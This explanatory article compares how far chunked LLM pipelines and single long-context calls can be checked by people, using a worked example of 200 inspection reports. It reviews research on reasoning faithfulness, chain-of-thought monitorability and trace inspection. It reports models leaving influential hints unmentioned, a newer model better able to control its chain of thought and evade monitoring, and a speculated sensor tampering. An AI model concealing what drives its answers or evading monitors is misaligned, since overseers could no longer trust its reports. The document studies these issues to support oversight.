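# Inspectability of Chunked Pipelines and Single Long-Context Calls for Human Oversight

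## What does each approach leave behind for a person to check?

Developers measure a large language model's input and output in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens that one call can hold. Someone with a question about a very long input, such as a book or several hundred documents, can use a model in two ways. In a single long-context call, the model receives the whole input at once and returns the answer. In a chunked pipeline, a program splits the input into pieces, calls the model on each piece, and merges the results in one or more further calls. The two approaches may give the same answer, but they leave very different records. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the answer has only that record and the original input to check. Inspectability is the degree to which a checker (a person, another model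 or an ordinary program) can examine how an answer was produced and find where it went wrong.

Developers adopted chunking because some texts were too long for one call, not to make the work easier to inspect. *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) presents chunking this way and compares two versions of it on cost alone, because the quality of a summary is hard to measure. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) gives the same reason for chunking, since books often exceed 100,000 tokens, more than many models of the time accepted. It also compares the chunked methods with a third method, which gives the model the full text of a book in one step. When a model can take the whole text, one possible reason to still split it is that chunking leaves intermediate work a person can read.

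### What a pipeline records

Every chunked pipeline has leaf calls, which read pieces of the original input, and at least one merge step, which combines earlier outputs. A merge step can be a call or a piece of code, and it usually runs without access to the original input. An intermediate output is anything a leaf call or merge step returns before the final answer. The trace is the full record, in order, of a run's prompts, intermediate outputs and code.

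The simplest arrangement, which programmers call map-reduce, applies one prompt to each piece independently and then merges the outputs in one step. If the outputs are too long for one prompt, the program can merge them in stages. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book summaries, gives a procedure for this hierarchical merging. The program splits a document of length L into non-overlapping chunks of length C, where C is smaller than the context window W. This gives L/C chunks, rounded up. The model summarises each chunk, then merges consecutive summaries until one remains. Each merging prompt includes the preceding summary at the same level, if there is one, and as many summaries to merge as fit while leaving room for the new summary. With 200 chunks and 40 summaries per merging prompt, a run would take 200 calls to summarise the chunks, five merges and a final merge, leaving 205 intermediate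 outputs in the trace for a person to check.

*BooookScore* also describes incremental updating. The model summarises chunk 1, then revises that summary as it receives each later chunk. When the summary exceeds a set length, a separate prompt compresses it. The trace is a series of drafts. A checker can find the draft in which a fact disappeared, but each draft depends on all the earlier ones, so an early mistake can persist through many later drafts. Both methods remain in use. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) adopts them for book-length documents and gives 2,048 tokens as an example chunk size.

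A pipeline can also be recursive, in which case a call divides its question into sub-questions and passes them to further calls, which may divide them again. The trace is then a tree, and the checker also has to examine how the work was split, because a model chose the split rather than a programmer.

A single long-context call also leaves a trace, consisting of the prompt, the answer, and any reasoning the model writes out.

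### Two hundred inspection reports

Suppose a company holds 200 site inspection reports of about 2,000 tokens each, or some 300,000 words in all. Each report covers one visit, and inspectors have visited every site several times. The company wants to know how many sites have two reports that record the same fault.

In a chunked pipeline, each of 200 leaf calls reads one report and returns a row with the site, the date and the faults. A matching step, which may be a model call or a few lines of code, groups the rows by site and counts the sites where a fault recurs. The trace contains the 200-row table, the matching step and the answer, say 17. A single call that receives all the reports also returns 17, perhaps with a paragraph naming some of the sites.

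| Mistake | What a reader of the pipeline's trace could see | What a reader of the single call's answer could see |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks a cracked seal that a report mentions in passing | The row lacks the seal; rereading that one report exposes the gap | Nothing, short of rereading the reports for that site |
| The model lists a fault that the report does not contain | The row disagrees with its report | The mistake, if the stated reasoning names the site and the fault |
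| Two rows for one site both list valve corrosion, and the matching step fails to pair them | The mistake is visible in the table, with no report open | Nothing, since the answer contains no separate matching step |
| One report records a leak at "the north pump", another a leak at "pump 2", and they are the same pump | Two rows that agree with their reports, and at most a reason for suspicion | Nothing, unless the stated reasoning discusses that pump |
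| The count exceeds the number of sites | The mistake, at once | The mistake, at once |

Checking every row in the table of faults against its report takes as long as reading all the reports. At 250 words a minute, each row takes about six minutes, so all 200 take about 20 hours. But the table lets a person choose what to check. They can sample rows or look only at the sites that came close to counting, and they can redo the matching without opening a report. A reader who has only the number 17 has to redo the whole task to find out whether it is right.

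Someone could ask the single call to write out the same 200 rows before its answer, and the two records would then look alike. But if the pipeline's matching step is code that receives only the table, the count must come from the table. In the single call, the model can see both the reports and its own rows when it writes the final number, and it may have drawn on either.

### Why researchers expected division to help

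The expectation that divided work is easier to oversee comes largely from research on factored cognition, the proposal that hard thinking can be split into small tasks, each done or checked by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought, a non-profit machine learning lab, named the idea and built tools based on it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. The person can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, and each copy also has 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 copies of its own. Two rounds of delegation put up to 10,000 assistants at the lowest level, none of whom needs to know the big picture.

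In a May 2018 talk, Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller described how people could work this way. Each person gets a workspace with one question. They can reply, write notes, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in other workspaces. Long texts are shared as pointers that a participant can open, so a question about a novel does not have to contain the novel. Only the question and the answers to sub-questions pass between workspaces, and nobody spends more than a short time in one. Stuhlmüller wanted this isolation so that no unobserved state could build up. The system records what information was available at each step, and a bad result would have to come from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. He said this was "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, though he thought it a much better starting point than a system trained only on success at a task.

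The recursive scheme goes back to Paul Christiano's work on amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to build a training signal for tasks that no person can do or judge alone. A person H receives a question Q and poses a sub-question Q₁, which the current model X answers with A₁. After k such exchanges, H writes an answer A, and the system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). A second model learns from these transcripts to imitate H's part, so the system can produce many more answers without H. X then learns to give those answers directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

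Their version for long inputs is close to a chunked pipeline. In their example, the question is what the largest risks would be in carrying out a hundred-page design document. H looks only at small parts of the document and breaks the question down until, the authors hope, each remaining question depends on isolated facts. The model that imitates H never sees the entire document, and a merge step usually doesn't either.

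Training discards the decomposition, however, so the paper is not an argument for inspectable answers. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to work in ways that do not mirror the steps that produced its training data. They consider this freedom important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. A model trained through amplification could therefore answer in what amounts to a single call. The experiments also settle little about real documents. They cover five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and use a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. Learning to imitate the decompositions took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the answers directly took tens of millions. That is encouraging for the claim that splitting a problem is easier than solving it,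 but Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

In a 2022 post that credits its ideas mainly to Christiano and Jon Uesato, Ought described a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based systems and favoured the process-based end. Process-based systems break tasks into parts that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly. Outcome-based systems rely on end-to-end optimisation, in which training adjusts every part to improve the final result, and people supervise only that result. Ought gave two reasons for its preference. First, good outcome data for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions are expensive or impossible to get. Second, a powerful system optimised for a measure of outcomes may eventually raise that measure by bad means, such as tampering with the sensors.

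The post draws an analogy with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to judge it by, and trusted it because they understood the deployment plan and the modules. A second example, on whether iron supplements would help a particular person, closely resembles the inspection pipeline. The reader collects candidate papers, asks the same questions of each (whether it addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable), discards those that fail, and combines the rest into an answer.

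This argument is mostly about how to train systems, and only part of it applies to a company that builds a pipeline from a model it has bought. The company supervises no training, and the model inside each leaf call is itself the product of end-to-end optimisation. Ought conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent. The pipeline still limits how much happens out of sight between readable outputs, because the model handles 2,000 tokens of input before it has to write something down, instead of 400,000. The case for this limit is also weaker for the inspection reports than for a forecast, since a person can find the true count in 20 hours.

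Ought also saw a threat to the readable steps. A developer with a sensible decomposition can nearly always improve its score by training all the parts together on the final result, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. The post cites MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. One of its networks looks like a model of the world because it maps a state and an action to the next state. But all the networks were trained jointly for reward, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognise. The same could happen to the table of faults. If a developer trained the leaf calls and the matching step together on the accuracy of the count, the word "corrosion" in a row might become a signal to the matching step, regardless of what the report described.

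### What the hope depends on

In August 2022, the safety researcher Lanham proposed overseeing language models through the reasoning that they write out. Stuhlmüller replied, in a comment collected in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, that this reasoning should be "legible, complete, and causally responsible for the conclusions". He called such reasoning authentic. Ought also wanted it to be competitive, with results at least as good as those of end-to-end systems. His reason for dividing the work into steps that do not share the larger context was that this enforces completeness and causal responsibility, whereas a model that thinks aloud in one long text might leave things out or base its conclusions on something other than the reasoning it wrote.

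Now suppose that a checker goes through the trace of the inspection pipeline and approves all 200 rows and the matching step. This approval is a good reason to believe the number 17 only under three conditions:

1. The steps determine the answer.
2. A checker can judge a step.
3. Correct steps add up to a correct whole.

Stuhlmüller requires reasoning to be complete, causally responsible and legible. If it meets the first two requirements, the steps determine the answer, and legibility is most of what a checker needs to judge a step. His list doesn't require that correct steps add up to a correct answer, which was the original bet of factored cognition. His 2018 talk treated how far cognitive work can be decomposed as an open question, and Christiano and colleagues likewise name as their key assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy.

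Reasoning is faithful when the steps a model states are what in fact determined its answer. A pipeline can guarantee this between calls, because code that receives only the table has to count from the table. It gives no such guarantee within a call. A leaf call that returns "valve corrosion" may add an explanation, but that explanation is no more certain to be the real reason for the entry than one given in a long call. Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reported that language models' answers depended on their written reasoning in some cases but not in others, varying with the task and the size of the model. This may matter little for the inspection reports, because a checker can compare the row with the report and disregard the explanation.

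That comparison concerns source faithfulness, which is whether an output agrees with the input text. An output can have this without faithful reasoning, or the reverse. A model may misread a report, enter a fault that the report doesn't contain, and base its count on that entry, in which case its reasoning is faithful even though the row is false. Or it may guess 17 and return it with an accurate account of a repeated leak at Site 14. A checker who confirms the leak has confirmed source faithfulness but learned very little about the number. In another comment, Stuhlmüller wrote that fine-tuning on human examples had reduced misrepresentations to about 10 per cent, which he called obviously unacceptable. That rate would affect 20 rows of the inspection table, though the models are several generations old and the figure is no guide to present error rates.

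A step is easy to judge when it is a list of faults and the report is 1,500 words long. It is harder to judge when the leaf call had to pick the most serious fault, or when the checker is not an engineer, and legible wording does not help in either case. Ought later used short arguments about film reviews to test how well people do when they see only single steps.

Even when each row is easy to judge, a long pipeline depends on many rows being correct. If each leaf call returned a correct row 99 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, all 200 rows would be correct in only about 13 per cent of runs (0.99 to the power of 200). Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this in their toy problems, where accuracy fell slightly with each further level of decomposition because a correct answer at one level required several correct answers from the level below. A wrong row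 makes the count wrong only if it creates or hides a repetition.

Errors of this sort are local because a checker can see them by comparing one step's output with that step's input. The matching step can also make local errors, such as failing to pair two rows that both list valve corrosion at the same site. A checker can find a global error only by comparing several pieces of the input, or by comparing the final answer with the whole input. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM* (2025) divides a system's loss of accuracy in a related way. "Model noise" is the decline of a single model as its input grows, "aggregator noise" is the loss from merging, and "task noise" is the loss that depends on how well the task decomposes. These terms describe the sources of lost accuracy rather than what a checker can see, but they roughly match the distinction between local and global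 errors. A leaf call's misreadings and a merge step's mistakes are mostly local, while a task that does not divide cleanly produces global errors. OpenAI's book summariser had this difficulty with whole novels.

The pump with two names is a small example of a global error. One report records a leak at the north pump. The other records a leak at pump 2 and mentions, in its site description, that pump 2 is the one on the north side. Both leaf calls correctly listed the faults, as instructed, but the matching step received two different pump names and nothing to show that they meant the same pump. A checker who compares each output with its input will approve every step, and the count will still be too low by one. In the single long-context call, the model had both reports and could have made the connection, but nobody can tell from the number 17 whether it did.

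## Do the recorded steps determine the answer?

As long as the matching step in the inspection pipeline receives only the table of faults, two sets of 200 reports that produce the same table must lead to the same count, apart from random variation in a model's output. In a single long-context call, the answer need not depend only on the written reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The reports remain in the same context, so the model could arrive at 17 from a general impression of them and still write out a tidy count of 17 sites.

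The pipeline restricts what can reach the answer, but a merge step can still ignore an output it received. If the matching step is a model call, it may skip row 143 and return 16. This is a fairly mild problem for oversight, because a person can redo the matching from the table and notice the discrepancy.

Memorised knowledge is harder to spot. If the merge step reads forty chapter summaries of a famous novel, the model may recognise the book and add an event that it learned in training but that none of the summaries mentions. How often models rely on memory instead of the supplied text depends heavily on the conditions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects earlier results that look contradictory. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a name in a passage, models kept their memorised answer 47 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent passages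 that contradicted what models had learned, and the models followed the passages 96 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages and saw memorised answers in fewer than 3.6 per cent of cases. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the text when they are less confident. The risk is small for a company's private inspection reports, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data, and larger for published books or famous court cases.

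A developer can also remove the guarantee on purpose by giving the merge step the original input. This might help with the pump that has two names, since the merge step could check the site description. But the merge step would then be like the single call, except that it would also read the table.

### Sub-questions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether answers depend more on the recorded steps when the model carries out those steps separately. Their method, factored decomposition, has three stages:

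1. **Decomposition.** The model reads a question and lists sub-questions. For "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" it asks when each band formed.
2. **Sub-question answering.** Each sub-question goes to a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. The answers (1996 and 2004) return to the first context, where the model updates its list and inserts answers into any sub-questions that refer to them. The two stages alternate until the model signals that it has enough.
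3. **Recomposition.** The model receives the original question, the answer choices and all the sub-questions with their answers, and picks a choice.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the same kind of sub-questions and answers but keeps them all in one context. They drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA questions need several facts, and the researchers kept only those with yes-or-no answers. StrategyQA questions require the reader to infer the steps needed to answer them, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. A single model, a fine-tuned version of the base model behind Anthropic's Claude 1.3, answered all 1,200 questions.

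| Measure, averaged over the four sets | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation sensitivity (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity (answers changed) | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change under bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Accuracy fell when the model used separate contexts, but it stayed above the 79.7 per cent the model reached from worked examples without written reasoning. The other three rows are attempts to measure reasoning faithfulness indirectly, because nobody could observe how the model reached its answers.

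For the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step, asked for an answer, and recorded how soon it matched the answer the model gave with the full reasoning. A higher score means that the model needed more of the reasoning. Both single-context methods usually reached their final answer early, which suggests that much of the later text made little difference. But a low score isn't necessarily a problem, because the first step may have settled the question, or the model may have known the answer without any steps.

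For the corruption test, the same model inserted a mistake into one step and regenerated the steps after it. The researchers then substituted the altered reasoning and asked for the final answer, repeating this for three randomly chosen steps in each sample. If the answer changes, it must have depended on the reasoning in some way, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the mistake dates The Shins to 1999, the correct answer is still yes, because Paramore formed in 2004. The regenerated steps may also repair the mistake. The 33.6 per cent result therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored its steps in the other two-thirds of cases. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that tests on whole chains also don't show how the dependence is spread over individual steps.

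The bias figure is the average of two tests. In one, the researchers arranged the worked examples so that the correct choice was always A, and scored only questions with a different correct choice. Accuracy changed little, falling by 1.2 points for chain of thought and 2.8 for decomposition in one context, and rising by 2.1 for separate contexts, a rise the researchers attributed to noise. In the other test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 21.3 points for chain of thought, 29.1 for decomposition in one context and 9.2 for separate contexts. The researchers never found either bias mentioned in the written reasoning, so something outside the stated steps had influenced the answers. The test doesn't show where that influence acted, because a suggestion can slant the steps themselves and the answer may then follow from them.

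A pipeline changes both the format of the reasoning and the isolation of the steps, and these results help separate the two effects. Writing sub-questions in one context raised corruption sensitivity by 19.1 points, and isolating them added only 4.9. For truncation sensitivity, the format added 0.9 points and isolation added 8.8. Under the suggested answer, the format alone increased the loss, while isolation reduced it by about 20 points. The evidence for isolation, the feature that chunked pipelines share, therefore comes mostly from the truncation and suggested-answer tests.

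Isolation protected the sub-answers from the user's suggestion only if the sub-questions didn't repeat it. If the shared prompt in a map-reduce pipeline includes the manager's expectation of about 17 sites, all 200 leaf calls will receive it. The remaining 9.2-point loss may also have arisen during recomposition, when the model sees the original question again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues anticipated that the model could still disregard sub-answers that did not fit its biases.

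Their samples show other gaps. Sometimes the sub-answers supported more than one choice and the model still picked the right one, so the record leaves out whatever decided the answer. In other cases, the model wrote a sub-question that could not be answered in a fresh context.

An appendix shows how this second failure can look like success. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the model would simply agree with users who first described their own views. Its answers disagreed with the user 14.7 per cent of the time with separate contexts and 4.7 per cent with chain of thought, while an unbiased model would have disagreed 50 per cent of the time. They did not count the higher rate as better faithfulness, because the model had reasoned openly about trying to match the user's views, and with separate contexts it had probably just failed to include those views in its sub-questions.

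This experiment is dated, and it tested only one model, from 2023, on short questions. The prompts contained no documents, so the model answered the sub-questions from memory, which is a different task from reading an inspection report in a leaf call. The experiment is still useful, mainly because it compared the same model with and without separation. The direction of the effect it found may hold for longer than the exact numbers.

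### Editing the steps

A more direct test is to change an intermediate output and see whether the answer changes to match. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Chain* with 12 open models on four tasks where the intermediate output strictly implies the answer. In the chemistry task, the model fills in a marking scheme of six to eight true-or-false items and adds up their weights to give a student's score. The researchers flipped an item and asked for the score again. They knew what the new score should be, so they could tell whether the model had used the edited scheme. The other tasks were fact-checking claims, checking statements against tables and predicting the output of short programs.

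Models often gave an answer that matched their own intermediate output but failed to update the answer when that output was edited. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases with a match fell by roughly 20 percentage points, on average, when the answer also had to match after the edit. The size of the drop depended on whether the model could get the answer some other way. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave matching answers in 83 per cent of chemistry cases before the edit, and in 70 per cent both before and after. For program outputs, the figures were 74 and 16 per cent. The model could read the program directly, and apparently did so instead of following the edited trace of variable values.

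Somov and colleagues also had the model pass its intermediate output to a tool that computed the answer. The gap then fell below three points in most of the combinations they tested. They concluded that much of the original gap came from models struggling to do the computation in context. On the program task, however, the larger models seemed to them to bypass the trace until the tool required it. Some of the improvement is built into the setup, because the tool computes the answer from the intermediate output. The same would be true of an inspection pipeline that does its matching in code.

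Telling the model to prioritise the intermediate output was much less reliable. With the strongest instruction, one 8-billion-parameter model improved from 52 to 63 per cent on the stricter chemistry measure but fell from 31 to 21 per cent on fact-checking. A developer who gives the merge step the reports but instructs it to count only from the table shouldn't assume it will do so.

Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. Anyone who fixes a bad row in a table should therefore check that the answer changed accordingly.

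The inputs in this study were short, the models ran with their built-in reasoning mode off, and the original input stayed in context throughout. The study therefore bears most directly on single calls and on merge steps that also receive the source. Two other papers describe ways to test separate steps. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) takes a customer-service pipeline of four model calls, replaces one call's output with that of a stronger model, and re-runs the later calls. *CausalFlow* (2026) searches failed runs of an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) for a single step whose replacement makes the run succeed.

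Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a long-input pipeline. In the inspection example, someone could add a second valve fault to the rows of a site that had only one, which should raise the count from 17 to 18. This would take little compute, because re-running the matching step takes one call and none of the 200 leaf calls has to run again. If the answer remains 17, the matching step missed or ignored the change. A few dozen such edits would give a rough estimate of how closely a model's merging follows the table, but would not show whether the original rows were right.

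### The single call's own record in 2026

Models now write much longer chains of thought than the model Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested, and developers use these chains for oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), called them a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour, and warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile. Chains of thought were already incomplete records of what influenced a model's answer. In an Anthropic test from April 2025, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

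Those figures may overstate how often reasoning is unfaithful, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. Zaman and Srivastava made this argument at the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful by the hint test were faithful by other measures. The test still shows that a reader can miss something that influenced the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the written steps had no influence.

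More recent evidence concerns monitorability, roughly how well an observer can identify what a model is doing, including whether it will cause harm. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to shape their reasoning text on request. But by September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had acknowledged that the new model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better able to control its chain of thought. OpenAI stressed that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, but also said the results underscored the need for auditing methods that look beyond the chain of thought.

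Monitorability declined even without any such instruction, which is the relevant case for an ordinary question about documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter, less informative chains of thought, and says the model seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words. Monitorability mostly recovered when the chains were longer. The record did not get worse everywhere, since in a few tests the final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them.

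The UK AI Security Institute measured how much Astra could do without written reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of competition maths problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. Maths problems also differ from counting faults in reports. But if a model can do more of a task without writing, a reader can be less sure that its text shows the work. Customers may not see even that text. In the institute's evaluations, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

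OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that this is a trend. Better base models and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could improve their ability to control what the chain of thought says. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor this way.

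Safety researchers worry about looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the sequence of hidden states in such a model as the causal path to the answer, and any text decoded along the way as only a readout. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra. The experts it interviewed were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

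Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer in models without that problem. The decline may therefore be partly due to what developers choose to train for. A company that buys access to a model has little say in that choice, but it can decide what a merge step receives.

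A chunked pipeline may well use the same models, and a leaf call could work out its row without any written reasoning. But the call still has to write the row, and a person can recount the sites from the same 200 rows that the matching step received.

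## Can people find errors when they are shown the steps?

People catch many of the errors in a short record, particularly those that contradict something else they can see. They are worse at noticing omissions, and they sometimes reject sound steps. Both failings matter for the inspection pipeline, because a person who reads the table of faults has to notice the row that omits the cracked seal and accept the rows that are correct.

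### One step at a time

In January 2020, Ought reported an experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which people judged arguments about texts they had not read. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it, for instance that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim had to be at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. Either way, the expert argued for it, using sub-claims to support it and quotations to support each sub-claim. A second expert who knew the review added quotations intended to undermine each step.

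Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw the claim, its sub-claims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

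Every argument came in three versions. Depth 0 was the bare claim, used to check whether people could guess the answer from general knowledge. When they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, no better than chance. Depth 1 attached quotations directly to the claim. Depth 2 put sub-claims between the claim and the quotations, which gave people an average of 4.2 steps to judge.

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
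|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 (claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 (claim and quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 (with sub-claims) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark for each depth after seeing the data. It chose the marks that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of acceptances correct. At depth 2, a step passed if roughly the most sceptical of its judges thought it at least 23 per cent likely. Under a more natural rule, where a step passed if about three-quarters of its judges rated it above 50 per cent, accuracy fell to 59 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same step, and said the results did not show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

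The method also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims at depth 2. Ought counted rejections by argument, not by step, but a rejection rate of about 19 per cent per step would produce that result if every step had the same chance of rejection and the judgements were independent. Some of the rejections were reasonable. Ought examined 12 true claims that failed under the more natural rule and found that the experts' mistakes in writing the claims or choosing the evidence had contributed substantially to eight of the failures.

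Wrong rejections add up over a long record, as errors do. A checker who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound rows would reject at least one row in about 87 per cent of flawless 200-row tables. The company would do better to reread the report behind each rejected row than to apply Ought's rule and discard the whole table.

Ought also looked at nine false claims that passed under the more natural rule. In eight, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was absent. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. They included nothing to show that the politics were the reason for the excitement, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this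 out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and there was no passage to quote that would show the evidence was missing.

Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that suited a depth-2 argument, so the results are weak evidence about arguments in general. The experiment is still a fairly demanding test of whether isolated checkers can judge a whole. Participants did better than people who saw only the claim, but the margin was small and depended on how Ought combined their answers. Checking a row of faults should be easier, because the checker can open the full report and doesn't have to interpret irony in a 200-character quotation.

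### Locating a failure when the right answer is known

Three years later, Ought had a more encouraging experience when the checkers were the people building the pipelines. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how they improved pipelines that answer questions about scientific papers for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. They started with a simple pipeline and ran it on papers for which they already had correct answers. For each wrong answer, they looked through the trace for the call that had failed, changed that call, and ran the pipeline again.

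They built a trace viewer for this purpose, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE). It records the inputs and outputs of every call and displays them in an expandable tree. A developer can also list all calls of one type in a sortable table and open any of them to see the exact prompt, with the inserted text in a different colour from the fixed instructions. In the inspection pipeline, someone could sort 200 leaf calls by site and open the two that disagree.

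One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo. In the original pipeline, a ranking model selected the most relevant paragraph of the trial's paper, and a language model answered from that paragraph. The pipeline answered correctly for 71 per cent of 48 trials. In all 14 of its mistakes, it missed a placebo that the trial had used.

The traces showed that the selection step had failed in all 14 cases. In ten, the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, so improving the second step could not have helped. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the language model failed to conclude that there was one. Reppert and colleagues therefore asked the same question of every paragraph and combined the answers, and accuracy rose to 98 per cent.

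They had also added a second route to the answer, which listed the groups in each trial and checked whether any of them received a placebo. This route contributed almost nothing, which was visible in the traces but not in the final score. Whenever it found a possible placebo group, it also flagged that participants might have known which group they were in, and returned "unclear".

The selection step also caused most of the errors in describing the placebo. Giving the language model several relevant paragraphs raised accuracy from 25 to 65 per cent of 20 trials. On whether participants had kept to their treatment, accuracy rose from 53 to 70 per cent of 135 answers. The design developed for that task raised accuracy on 100 questions about language-processing papers from 38 to 69 per cent.

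Not all of this improvement came from splitting the work or reading traces. On the treatment task, better selection raised accuracy to 61 per cent, and worked examples from experts accounted for the rest of the gain. On the language-processing papers, selection raised accuracy to 55 per cent and examples raised it to 69. A simple keyword search correctly identified whether there was a placebo in 94 per cent of trials, though it described only 10 per cent of the placebos correctly. No second team tried to improve the same pipelines without the traces, so the study can't show how much ICE itself contributed.

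This work differs most from oversight in what the inspector knew. Reppert and colleagues state that the supervisor was the developer, who always had the correct answer. The developer opened a trace because they knew the system's answer was wrong, and they only had to find where the error occurred. The company with the inspection reports has the number 17 and no reason to suspect it is wrong.

An engineer could count recurring faults by hand at 20 sites, compare the results with the pipeline's, and use the trace to explain each disagreement. This would take extra work, but it would reproduce the conditions under which trace reading worked. It would improve the pipeline's handling of similar reports, but would not show which results from the remaining sites were wrong.

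### Readers who do not know the answer

User studies come closer to the company's situation, since participants must decide for themselves whether an answer is right. Two studies from 2022 were favourable to intermediate outputs. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai gave 20 people chains of model calls whose intermediate outputs they could see and edit. They produced better results than with a single prompt, and found the system more transparent and easier to control. This is evidence that people can use intermediate outputs to steer a model, but the study did not measure how many planted errors they caught.

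Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl tested something closer to error detection in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. Participants who saw sub-questions and the model's answers to them became better at predicting whether the model would answer the full question correctly. However, the sub-questions were separate probes of what the model knew, not steps it had used.

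In more recent studies, researchers plant errors in a record and ask people to find them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 participants four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems. Participants had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time with ordinary text, and 80.6 per cent when the interface showed one step at a time and gave each quantity its own colour. Success rose to 82.5 per cent with a version laid out like computer code and 85.6 per cent with a diagram that had arrows between quantities. Participants were also quickest with the diagram, taking 57.9 seconds a question compared with 64.7 for text.

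Zhou and colleagues generated all four displays from the same underlying solution, so the comparison isolates layout fairly well. It provides weaker evidence about false alarms, because their collection had 450 flawed solutions and only 50 sound ones. In a real pipeline, most solutions would usually be sound.

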